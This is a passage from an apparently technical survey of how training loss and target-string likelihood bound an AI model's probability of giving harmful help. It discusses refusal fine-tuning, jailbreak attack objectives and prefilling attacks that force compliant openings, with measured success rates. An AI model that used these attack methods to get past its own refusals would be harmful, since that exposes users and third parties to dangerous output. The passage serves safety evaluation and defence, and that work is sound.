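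Response length weakens the limit far more. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which only guarantees that the probability of compliance is at most 86 percent. Very different models can have this loss. One gives an 86 percent probability to a compliant first token and otherwise matches the data. Another has a chance of just under 1 percent of turning toward compliance at each token, which also gives a total probability of 86 percent over the response. A third never complies, and its excess loss comes entirely from the wording of its refusals. To guarantee that the probability of compliance is at most 1 percent for 200-token responses, the average excess loss must be below 0.00005 nats per token.

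The bound also doesn't show whether training will reach a small KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that its analysis doesn't establish this for fine-tuning on limited data, and that its results may not hold for a different distribution of prompts.

### Loss from harmless variety

The loss a developer sees during training is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, which is the log loss that even a perfect model would have. Suppose the responses to a request in the data are 1,024 different refusals, all equally common. The entropy is ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats, so a model that matches the data perfectly and never complies still has a loss of 6.93. Using this loss in the bound in place of the KL divergence gives an upper limit of 99.9 percent on the probability that the model complies.

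Comparing two models' losses on the same data cancels the entropy, which is the same for both, but the comparison can still mislead. Suppose the first model always refuses. It uses one of the 1,024 wordings 90 percent of the time and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among the others, which gives it a loss of 9.22 nats. The second model complies 86 percent of the time and, when it refuses, uses all the wordings equally often. Its loss is 8.93 nats, so a developer who picks the model with the lower loss gets the one that usually complies.

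Chen and colleagues point out that in general nobody can estimate the KL divergence, because it depends on the data's true probabilities, which are unknown. Developers use the log loss in practice because it is an upper bound on the KL divergence that they can estimate. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, is an exception because the teacher model's probabilities are available. A developer can therefore subtract the teacher's entropy from the log loss to get the KL divergence, though this still combines differences in wording with differences in behavior.

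### A rare failure in an average loss

Averaging over prompts also hides failures. Suppose a model shows the unwanted behavior half the time on one prompt in a thousand and matches the data on all other prompts. Its excess loss on the failing prompts is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so the average excess over all prompts is 0.0007 nats per response. For 200-token responses, this is 0.0000035 nats per token.

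A difference this small is hard to measure. If the losses of individual test responses have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over a million responses has a standard error of 0.01 nats, about fourteen times the difference. Scoring two models on the same responses cancels some of this noise, but the developer would still need a second model known not to have the failure.

The KL bound is correct here. An average excess of 0.0007 nats limits the average probability of the behavior to 0.07 percent, and the true average is 0.05 percent. But the bound doesn't show whether the probability is spread thinly over all prompts or concentrated on a few. The same excess would allow the behavior to occur 99 percent of the time on one prompt in about 6,600.

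A model with a low average loss can thus be either safe or dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore adds a requirement about training. Among all predictors within a narrow band of loss, training must not raise the dangerous share by more than a constant factor above its value under the distribution from which training starts. In support of this requirement, the paper notes that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors on the predictions that the safety check uses, yet remain accurate enough to keep its loss low. The safety claim depends on how training selects among models with nearly the same loss, which can't be determined from the loss value.

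### Equal likelihood, different greedy output

Even on a single prompt with a single reference text, the total loss doesn't determine what greedy decoding will produce. Compare two texts of five tokens each:

| | Token probabilities | Probability of the text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 0.01, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0100 | 4.61 |
| Second text | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0102 | 4.58 |

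At temperature 1, sampling produces each text about once in a hundred tries. Greedy decoding never produces the first text if a single other token has the remaining 99 percent at the first position, even though the model would complete the text with certainty after its first token. Greedy decoding always produces the second text if the remaining 60 percent at each position is split equally between two other tokens, because the reference token is then the most likely one every time.

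The two texts also have different probabilities at temperatures between 0 and 1. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the first text appears about once in 10,000 tries and the second about once in 43.

A total loss below ln 2 = 0.693 guarantees that greedy decoding reproduces the reference text, because every token must then have a probability above one half. For 200 tokens, this means an average loss below 0.0035 nats per token. The guarantee rarely applies when a prompt has many acceptable responses, since no single response is likely to have a probability above one half. A loss this low is also not necessary, since greedy decoding can produce a text whose loss is far above the threshold, as the second text shows.

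### A guarantee that does not depend on length

If the excess loss per token stays the same, the KL bound gets weaker as responses get longer. More training data could offset this, but the KL divergence itself may be harder to reduce for long responses. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single adjustable weight and show that, for any method of choosing a model from the family, some data distribution leads to a KL divergence of at least T/(4n) with at least 25 percent probability. Here T is the number of tokens per response and n is the number of training responses.

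*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) obtains a guarantee without T, the number of tokens in the response, by using a different distance. The paper studies imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded examples. Training a language model on text is a special case in which the tokens are the actions. In earlier theory, errors compound because one wrong action can lead to a situation that the examples don't cover, where more errors follow. If a full response gets a score between 0 and 1, the earlier bound on the drop in score is, up to a constant, T times the error rate per token. An error rate of 0.1 percent over 200 tokens allows a drop of about 0.2.

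Their analysis uses the squared Hellinger distance between the data's distribution and the model's:

D²(P, Q) = sum over all responses y of (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

The squared Hellinger distance D² between the data distribution and the model ranges from 0 to 2 and is never larger than the KL divergence. If a response has probability 0.001 in the data and 0 under the model, it adds 0.001 to D² but makes the KL divergence infinite. If a behavior is absent from the data, each response y that shows it adds its model probability Q(y) to D², so the behavior's total probability under the model is at most D².

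Suppose the family contains M models, one of which matches the data exactly. Training picks the model with the lowest total log loss on n independent training responses. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that model satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

With a million candidate models, 10,000 training responses and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. A behavior absent from the data then has a probability of at most 0.37 percent on average over prompts, whether responses have 20 tokens or 2,000.

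Foster and colleagues also use the distance to bound how far the learner's score falls below the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's average score is at most 4R × D² lower, where R is the range of the total score. The proof considers the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a response. This probability is the same whether one follows the learner's text or the expert's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. The analysis counts the whole response as lost from the first departure, so compounding errors add nothing to the bound.

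For an expert whose actions are random, the bound has an additional term that grows with the square root of the product of the squared distance and a variance. This variance is no larger than the variance of the expert's total score. An expert may choose the wording of its refusals at random, but if a judge gives every wording the same score, the variance is zero and the additional term disappears.

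Three assumptions limit how far the guarantee applies to a language model. The family has to contain the data distribution. The total score has to stay within a fixed range, which is natural when the full response gets a single score but not when reward accumulates with every token. The model also has to use the same weights at every position, as transformers (the usual architecture of language models) do, because with separate weights ln M would grow with the response length.

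The number of possible models is another obstacle. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. With that many, the formula limits a behavior's probability to below 1 only if there are at least about 180 billion training responses. Chen and colleagues concede that measures of a model family's size are conservative for modern networks, so the theorem is more useful for explaining how error depends on length than for predicting a particular model's error.

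Foster and colleagues tested the dependence on length by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, which ensured that the family contained the expert. The lost score did not grow with the number of steps for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider. The loss did grow with length in a language task, where the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert network, as judged by the size of its weights. The ln M term in the formula accounts for this complexity, so performance can still differ between long and short responses even when T does not appear in the guarantee.

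### When no model in the family fits the data

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that some model in the family matches the data. They compare the trained model with the best one in the family:

D² of the trained model ≤ C × (D² of the best model) + an error that vanishes with more data

With log loss, the factor C can grow in proportion to the length T, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. For 200-token responses, training could then produce a model with a squared distance of 0.02, up to constants, when the best model in the family has a squared distance of 0.0001. The limit on an absent behavior would rise from 0.01 percent to 2 percent. If some models in the family give almost no probability to tokens that occur in the data, C can be infinite.

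*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the cause. Every token is 0 or 1, and the model has a single weight θ between 0 and 1. When responses are 400 tokens long, 1/400 of the prompts are of a rare kind that always gets a response of all ones. On the remaining, common prompts, every token is a fair coin flip. The model gives a 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) on rare prompts and 1/(1 + e^(−θ/20)) on common ones.

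| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 on rare prompts | 50% | 73% |
| Probability of a 1 on common prompts | 50% | 51.25% |
| Loss on a rare prompt (nats) | 277 | 125 |
| Excess loss on a common prompt (nats) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Squared Hellinger distance over all prompts | 0.005 | 0.066 |

Log loss is lowest at θ = 1. The loss falls by 152 nats on each rare prompt, which lowers the average by 0.38 nats, more than the 0.125 added by the common prompts. But this reduction has no practical value, because a model that generates ones 73 percent of the time still almost never produces 400 in a row. The common responses also contain 205 ones on average instead of 200, and the squared distance is 13 times as large.

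A type of prompt that occurs with frequency r can add at most 2r to the squared distance but on the order of r × T to the log loss, so rare prompts have more influence over the fit when responses are longer. The one-weight filter with the translated security documents failed for a similar reason.

A different training method can avoid most of this amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a known statistical method, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant factor C. The estimator compares pairs of models by their probabilities for whole responses and uses a bounded score, so no single response can dominate. But it has to find the model with the best worst-case score against the others, which is impractical for a large family of models.

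Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits the model one position at a time can multiply the best model's squared distance from the true distribution by a factor proportional to T, the number of tokens, even if it is given the true distribution. However, the family in the proof has separate weights for each position, and its best model has a squared distance of only 2^(−T). For 200 tokens this is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which remains negligible after multiplication by 200. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a stronger construction open. The example by Jiang and colleagues is better evidence that ordinary log loss can do harm, because its errors are larger and its positions share a weight.

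Jiang and colleagues then ask what an efficient algorithm can achieve if it has to return a model from the family. Their algorithm reduces the influence of training responses that have an unusually large effect on the weights, with a penalty that is small for discounting a few responses and large for discounting many. It also adds back a small multiple s of the ordinary gradient, because otherwise the few badly fitting responses could still stall progress. If these responses make up a share a of the data, the two errors are about a/s and s × T × a. They are equal when s = 1/√T, and each is then about √T × a.

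The algorithm's factor C is therefore at most of order √T or the number of weights, whichever is smaller. For responses of 10,000 tokens, √T is 100. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Jiang and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the family can do fundamentally better for families of every size. The square root comes from requiring the algorithm to be efficient, since the ρ-estimator shows that the data contain enough information for a constant factor. The proofs cover models with two possible tokens and fixed features, where only the weights on the features are learned. Whether an efficient algorithm could beat the square root by returning a model from outside the family remains open.

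*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves a constant factor for models trained token by token. This is compatible with the results above because the paper measures the distance to the best model by the KL divergence over the whole response, which can be large even when the Hellinger distance is small. In the example with the single weight, every model has a KL divergence of at least 0.313 nats, however long the responses are. A model with that divergence could give a behavior absent from the data a probability of up to 27 percent, whereas the squared Hellinger distance at θ = 0 allows at most 0.5 percent. A constant multiple of the best KL divergence is therefore a weak guarantee in this example.

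### Coverage of good responses

Some applications don't need every response to be good. In mathematics or programming, a system can draw N responses, check them all and keep the best. Chen and colleagues argue that what matters for this use is coverage, which they define through the ratio between a response's probability in the data and under the model:

Cov_N = the probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N, for a prompt x and a response y from the data

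A response with probability 0.5 in the data and 0.01 under the model has a ratio of 50, so it counts as a failure for N = 10 but not for N = 100. Cov_N is the share of responses in the upper tail of this ratio, so a lower value is better. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm.

A small KL divergence guarantees good coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e) for N above e. For long responses, however, the guarantee requires many attempts. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most ε takes roughly exp(KL/ε) attempts, or about 485 million for a KL divergence of 2 nats and a failure rate of 10 percent.

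Training with log loss often achieves much better coverage than this. Suppose one response in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and a training set of 500 contains none of them. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives this kind probability 0, so its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage fails on only 0.1 percent of responses. Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this type for model families that contain the data distribution. Their bound on Cov_N does not explicitly depend on response length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. In an experiment with three response lengths, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length while coverage stayed the same.

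Lower log loss can nevertheless come with worse coverage. This happened in the graph experiment described earlier because the training data mixed two rules. The model had to find a path through a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data showed only one. In 90 percent of graphs, a rule based on odd and even node numbers selected this path, and in the other 10 percent the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. Coverage was best partway through fine-tuning, when the model had learned both rules about equally well. After that, the model lowered its loss further by shifting probability from the rare rule to the common one.

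A simplified version with two paths shows why this hurts success over repeated attempts. Suppose the model can't tell the kinds of graph apart and chooses the common rule's path with probability q:

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Failure in all of ten attempts | 0.1% | 3.5% |

Minimizing log loss gives q = 0.9, which is better for a single attempt but much worse for ten. Here it favors the common prompts over the rare ones, the reverse of the example by Jiang and colleagues. Which group does worse depends on how much fitting each one would lower the loss.

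Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for selecting a checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) for repeated attempts. It compares each checkpoint with every rival and counts the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This requires only the models' probabilities, not the unknown probabilities of the data.

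Coverage doesn't guarantee safety, because its definition considers only responses drawn from the data. Suppose the data contain only refusals, and a model gives each refusal half the probability it has in the data and gives the remaining 50 percent to harmful help. The ratio of data probability to model probability is 2 for every refusal, so Cov_N is zero for all N above 2. This is perfect coverage, yet the model gives harmful help half the time. In general, perfect coverage at N = 100 guarantees only that good responses have a total probability above 1 percent. The KL divergence in the example is 0.693 nats, which correctly bounds the probability of harmful help at 50 percent.

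Chen and colleagues also define coverage for final answers, adding the probabilities of all texts that reach the same answer. This fits a behavioral goal better because it ignores differences in wording, but it still measures only whether good outcomes are likely enough to turn up in repeated attempts. That is enough when a checker discards the bad attempts, but a chatbot usually shows its user the first response it generates, and an attacker who can draw many responses will keep the harmful ones.

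## One target string in place of many possible answers

The guarantees for full responses compare a model with a distribution of training text. Attacks and many measurements of refusal instead use the likelihood of one fixed text given one prompt. Two inequalities relate that likelihood to the probability of a behavior.

### What a single likelihood proves

Let B be the set of responses that give harmful help on a prompt x. If y is a complete response in B, its probability is one term of the sum that makes up P(B | x), so

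P(B | x) ≥ p(y | x) = e^(−loss on y)

If r is a complete refusal, it lies outside B, and B can have at most the probability that r leaves over:

P(B | x) ≤ 1 − p(r | x) = 1 − e^(−loss on r)

| Loss on the text (nats) | If the text is harmful help, P(B) is at least | If the text is a refusal, P(B) is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 90% |
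| 6.93 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A low loss proves that the model is weak on a prompt if the target is a harmful response, or safe on it if the target is a refusal. A high loss proves nothing in either case. For example, if the loss on one harmful response is 6.93, the model might give harmful help once in a thousand tries or every time. The refusal bound is the limit 1 − exp(−KL) for data that contain a single response. Such data have no entropy, so the loss equals the KL divergence.

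Both inequalities require the probability of a complete response. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) includes the probability of the end token in the probability of a string. Without that token, the product of token probabilities is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text. The three-token refusal "I can't help" had a probability of 0.684, which would limit the probability of harmful help to 31.6 percent. But if the model stops after those words only half the time, the complete refusal has a probability of 0.342 and the limit rises to 65.8 percent, because some of the longer responses may go on to give harmful help.

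### Adding up known responses

Knowing the probabilities of several responses tightens the bounds, because those probabilities can be added. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Rewording the prompt without changing its information shifts their probabilities from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.40. The loss on "urgent review" doubles from 0.80 to 1.61, while the probability of an urgent recommendation stays at 0.60.

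A refusal can be worded in many ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, estimates a model's refusal probability by summing over a list of common openings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log probability of just one, "I can't". This opening begins about 88 percent of the refusals that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave on 11,000 prompts. But when a refused prompt was paired with an answered one, the opening was more probable for the refused prompt in only about 76 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

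A list of refusal phrases that works for one model can miss most refusals from another. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a search for typical phrases detected only 36 percent of the refusals in a set of 50 hand-labeled responses, while a safety classifier detected 84 percent. The phrase search never labeled a compliant answer as a refusal, so all its errors lowered the estimated refusal rate.

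*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies both inequalities systematically. Its program keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one, using one pass through the model each time. An automatic check labels each complete response acceptable or unacceptable. The total probability of the acceptable responses found so far is a lower bound on the probability of acceptable behavior, and 1 minus the total probability of the unacceptable ones is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the responses not yet labeled.

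Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, with responses of at most 32 tokens and up to 2,500 passes per prompt. On average, 21 to 39 percent of the probability remained unresolved, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability of a toxic response was between 61 and 99.6 percent. These bounds are enough to call the model unsafe on these prompts. However, the number of likely partial responses grows with length, and they name longer responses as an open problem.

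A lower bound alone can leave far more uncertainty. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful responses and added up their probabilities to get a lower bound on the total. For one prompt, this bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens gave an upper bound of 5.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. For another prompt and model, the two bounds were 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 28 percent. The lower bounds are mathematically certain and prove that the models can produce harmful responses, but their small size doesn't show that the models are safe, because the true probabilities could be many orders of magnitude higher.

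An upper bound on the probability of each harmful response may also give only a weak limit on the total probability of all such responses. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a certificate that limits the probability of any single response in a forbidden set, whatever the prompt. This is a strong guarantee about each response, but if the set has a million responses and each has a probability of up to one in ten million, their total can reach 10 percent.

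### Targeting only the opening

Attack objectives usually target a short compliant opening instead of a complete harmful answer. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix* that this is less restrictive, because the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that start with it. The drawback is that some of those responses are harmless.

For an opening a, the probability of the behavior splits into two parts:

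P(B) = P(a) × P(B | a) + P(B without a)

The first part is the probability of the opening times the chance of harm after it. The second covers harmful responses that start differently. The loss on the opening depends only on P(a), so it can rank two prompts in the wrong order:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Loss on the opening (nats) | 0.51 | 1.61 |
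| Chance of harm after the opening | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability of harm through the opening | 0.03 | 0.18 |

If all harmful responses begin with the target opening, the second prompt is six times as dangerous as the first, although its loss is more than three times as high. The first prompt resembles a case that *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which a model gave the opening a probability above 60 percent and then continued harmlessly.

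Without information about the continuation, the opening's likelihood doesn't bound the behavior. Even at a loss of zero, where the opening is certain, P(B) equals the chance of harm after it, which can be anything from 0 to 1. This changes if the opening already contains the harm. Nazeri and colleagues assume that nothing a model adds later can make a harmful text harmless, so they can stop as soon as a partial response is harmful and count the probability of all its continuations as harmful. This method doesn't apply to a merely compliant opening, which contains nothing harmful yet.

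Forcing a model to start with a given opening makes it possible to measure the chance of harm after that opening. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) did this with five models and found harmful continuations in 49.6 percent of cases on average. After the paper's defensive training, the average was 21.7 percent, and three of the models were at or below 5.5 percent. Training can therefore reduce P(B | a), which makes the model safer even if the opening stays equally likely. An evaluation that records only the loss on the opening would miss this improvement.

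A model can also produce harmful output that doesn't begin with the target string. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the successful attacks produced text close to the target, but some produced text quite far from it.

### A better refusal score and more harmful help

Refusal training can go wrong in a similar way even when its target is a complete response. Suppose a model has four possible responses to a dangerous request, and the training data contain only refusal A:

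| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Refusal B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Partial help | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Full help | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss on refusal A (nats) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Probability of unwanted help | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The loss improves, but the model now gives unwanted help 35 percent of the time instead of 20. Refusal A gained probability from refusal B, which was just as good, and refusal B lost so much that both kinds of help also became more likely. The upper bound on unwanted help was correct both times, but it fell from 50 to 40 percent while the actual probability rose. This can happen whenever the actual probability starts below the new bound.

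If the model could adjust each response's score separately, a small gradient step on this loss would lower the scores of the other three responses in the example. Real models use the same weights for all responses, so an update that raises the score of refusal A can also raise the score of a partly helpful answer with similar wording.

A loss of zero still gives the right behavior, because the model then always gives refusal A and never helps. The bound guarantees that unwanted help is below its original 20 percent only once refusal A has a probability above 0.80, which means a loss below 0.223. Between 0.69 and 0.223, unwanted help can rise or fall as the loss improves. An objective that targets a compliant opening has no such threshold, because harm after the opening can be unlikely even at a loss of zero.

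A loss on the whole set of refusals would have shown the problem. In the example, the negative logarithm of the combined probability of refusals A and B rises from 0.22 to 0.43. Zhu and colleagues write the ideal objective for an attack in the same form, with the sum over all harmful responses inside the logarithm, and note that it is impractical to compute. They distinguish it from the usual fine-tuning loss, which adds up the log probabilities of separate responses.

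If the data contain refusals A and B equally often, the usual loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half, while the loss on the set is lowest whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. Still, training on both refusals would have discouraged the change in the example, because the average loss rises from 0.95 to 1.75. Including more wordings in the data therefore protects against this particular change, but it also trains the model to match their frequencies.

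### An attacker can only change the prompt

A loss of zero on a complete harmful response would mean that the attack always succeeds, but an attacker usually can't reach zero. Because the model's weights stay fixed, each prompt gives one fixed distribution over responses, and the attacker can only choose among these distributions.

Suppose only two prompts are available:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
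|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target response | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Probability of other harmful responses | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Loss on the target (nats) | 3.91 | 6.91 |
| Total probability of harmful help | 3% | 50.1% |

The prompt with the lower loss is by far the worse attack, because any harmful response counts as a success but the loss depends only on the likelihood of the target string. As with the one-weight filter for security documents, the choice of prompts is too restricted for classification calibration or the psi-transform to guarantee anything about the best prompt an attacker can find.

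The restriction also limits what a developer can conclude from a failed attack. If no prompt brings the loss on the target below 5 nats, the target has a probability of less than 0.7 percent on every prompt tried. Other harmful responses may still be common on some of those prompts, and the search does not select for them because it minimizes only the loss on the target.

### Target loss and observed success

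Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, compared the loss on a target text with the outcome of attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. In about 82 percent of pairs, the successful attempt had a lower loss than the failed one. The losses of the two groups still overlapped considerably. High losses mostly went with failure, but many attempts also failed at a loss below 0.3, so a low loss did little to distinguish success from failure.

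This result covers one model, and Xie and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the response contained none of the usual refusal phrases. This test favors the loss on a compliant opening, because a model that starts by agreeing is less likely to use those phrases, even if it then gives no real help.

Zhu and colleagues tested four models using a stricter standard that counted incomplete and off-topic answers as failures. They found that a lower loss meant fewer outright refusals but hardly any more successes, because other kinds of failure mostly replaced the refusals. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding if the loss on an opening mainly predicts whether the model refuses.

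In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses during an attack to measure both how often the model refused and how harmful its other responses were. Refusals became rarer, but the harmfulness of the remaining responses barely changed. The target text may not be the cause, because the researchers saw much the same pattern with an objective based on judged outcomes and could not explain it.

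*GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) describes a small test on a model that doesn't write its text strictly from left to right. The only successful attempt had one of the worst losses. A single success is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the larger studies' finding that the lowest loss is a poor way to choose among attempts.

### The requirement of a consistent attack loss

Researchers who test defenses encountered this problem before they worked mainly on language models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defenses for classifiers and circumvented all of them, although most of the original papers had included attacks designed for their own defense. One of its rules for a sound test is that the attack loss must be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack.

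They separate this requirement from the more familiar problem of losses that are hard to optimize. A better search algorithm can help with those, but if the loss is inconsistent, an attack may fail even when the algorithm finds the optimum. The failure then looks like evidence that the defense works. Five of their thirteen case studies illustrate this problem.

The rule is stricter than statistical consistency, which concerns only what happens as the excess loss goes to zero. The loss on a complete harmful response is statistically consistent when the attacker can reach every distribution, because zero loss means certain success. It fails the stricter rule, as the two prompts with losses of 3.91 and 6.91 show. The loss on a compliant opening fails both standards, and Geisler and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, call it inconsistent.

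Developers should therefore judge an attack by the model's responses, not by the loss. A successful attack is evidence of a weakness whichever loss the search used, but a failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the loss would have led the search to harmful responses if any existed.

### When the likelihood is the goal

For some behaviors, the target string is the whole set. A tool call is a piece of text that makes other software act, such as a command to send a payment. Suppose the unwanted behavior is one specific call, with a fixed amount and a fixed account, and the software accepts only one way of writing it. If the call is the complete response, then B has a single member and both sides of the first inequality are equal:

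P(B | x) = p(y | x) = e^(−loss on y)

A loss of 0.105 now means that the model makes the call 90 percent of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and a loss of 6.93 means that it does so once in a thousand tries, so a high loss is now evidence of safety. Every reduction in the loss makes the call more likely, which meets the requirement of Tramèr and colleagues. This holds even though an attacker can reach only some distributions, because among any set of distributions, the one with the lowest loss also produces the call most often.

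The refusal token is also an exact string, as are Wu and Hilton's single target tokens. Their task was difficult because prompts that lead to the target token are rare, and differences in wording did not contribute.

A small change in the definition can make more than one string correct. If the software accepts the amount and the account in either order, the model might write one version with a probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.45. The loss on the first version is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50 percent chance, but the payment goes out 95 percent of the time. With two versions, a developer can add the probabilities. If the model may write an explanation before the call, the developer would have to sum over every possible explanation, so an exact calculation is again infeasible.

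Wadhwa and colleagues tested an intermediate case where a response was unacceptable if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. The list made it possible to check responses exactly. With responses of at most 16 tokens, random sampling classified the prompts about as well as their program did, but needed 13 times as many passes through the model. For each of the five models, they certified with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their test distribution had more than a 10 percent chance of producing a listed address.

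The equality also holds only for one prompt at a time. Suppose a model should make a particular call on each of two prompts. A model that makes the call with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other has an average loss of 1.20. A model that makes it with probability 0.45 on both has a lower average loss, 0.80, but makes the call less often, 45 percent of the time on average compared with 50 percent for the first model.

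## Refusal fine-tuning and the first few tokens

Refusal fine-tuning lowers the token-level loss on written refusals. A low enough excess loss guarantees that a model rarely gives harmful help in responses it writes from the beginning. But the loss covers only the model's predictions within refusals, so it doesn't depend on what the model would write after a compliant opening. Suppose a model refuses 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise opens with "Sure" and gives full instructions. Its excess loss can be as low as 0.001 nats. Another model that opens with "Sure" just as often but then declines can have the same loss.

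These two models behave very differently when someone else writes the opening of a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this by supplying the first words and letting the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. Refusal training makes a compliant opening rare, but it may not change the probability that a harmful continuation follows one.

### The change at each token position

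In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured where in a response safety training changes a model's predictions. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had no safety training. For each of 330 harmful instructions, a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied a harmful answer. At each token of the answer, they gave both versions the instruction and the preceding tokens, then computed the KL divergence of the chat version's next-token probabilities from the base version's. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

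Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 later. The later predictions also change, but less. Some of the divergence has little to do with safety. Most of the tokens that Bach and colleagues listed as favored more by the base model than by the chat model were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens.

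A second experiment shows why a change to the opening can be enough to pass an ordinary safety test. Qi and colleagues forced the base models to start with a refusal phrase, let them continue freely, and had GPT-4 judge the results:

| Forced opening | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
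| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the requested content, so the base models had already learned to keep refusing once a response began with a refusal. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Raising the probability of those opening words would by itself account for most of its measured safety.

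The reverse experiment forced the chat version of Llama-2-7B to begin its response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The model gave almost no harmful responses when no tokens were forced, but it gave them 42.1 percent of the time after five forced tokens and 57.0 percent after forty.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the contexts that occur in training. People who write refusals for fine-tuning don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the language model's own responses. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a compliant opening that the reward model could penalize.

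### Training on responses that recover

The first remedy Qi and colleagues tried was to put the missing contexts into the data. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the chat model on the loss

−ln p(refusal | instruction, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

The harmful tokens were only context, so the loss didn't reward the model for producing them. Half the time the number of harmful tokens, k, was 0, which gave ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100, so the text switched abruptly from instructions for a crime to "I cannot fulfill your request". To preserve the model's other behavior, the training data also included its own earlier responses to harmless requests, which had 80 percent of the weight in the loss.

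| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

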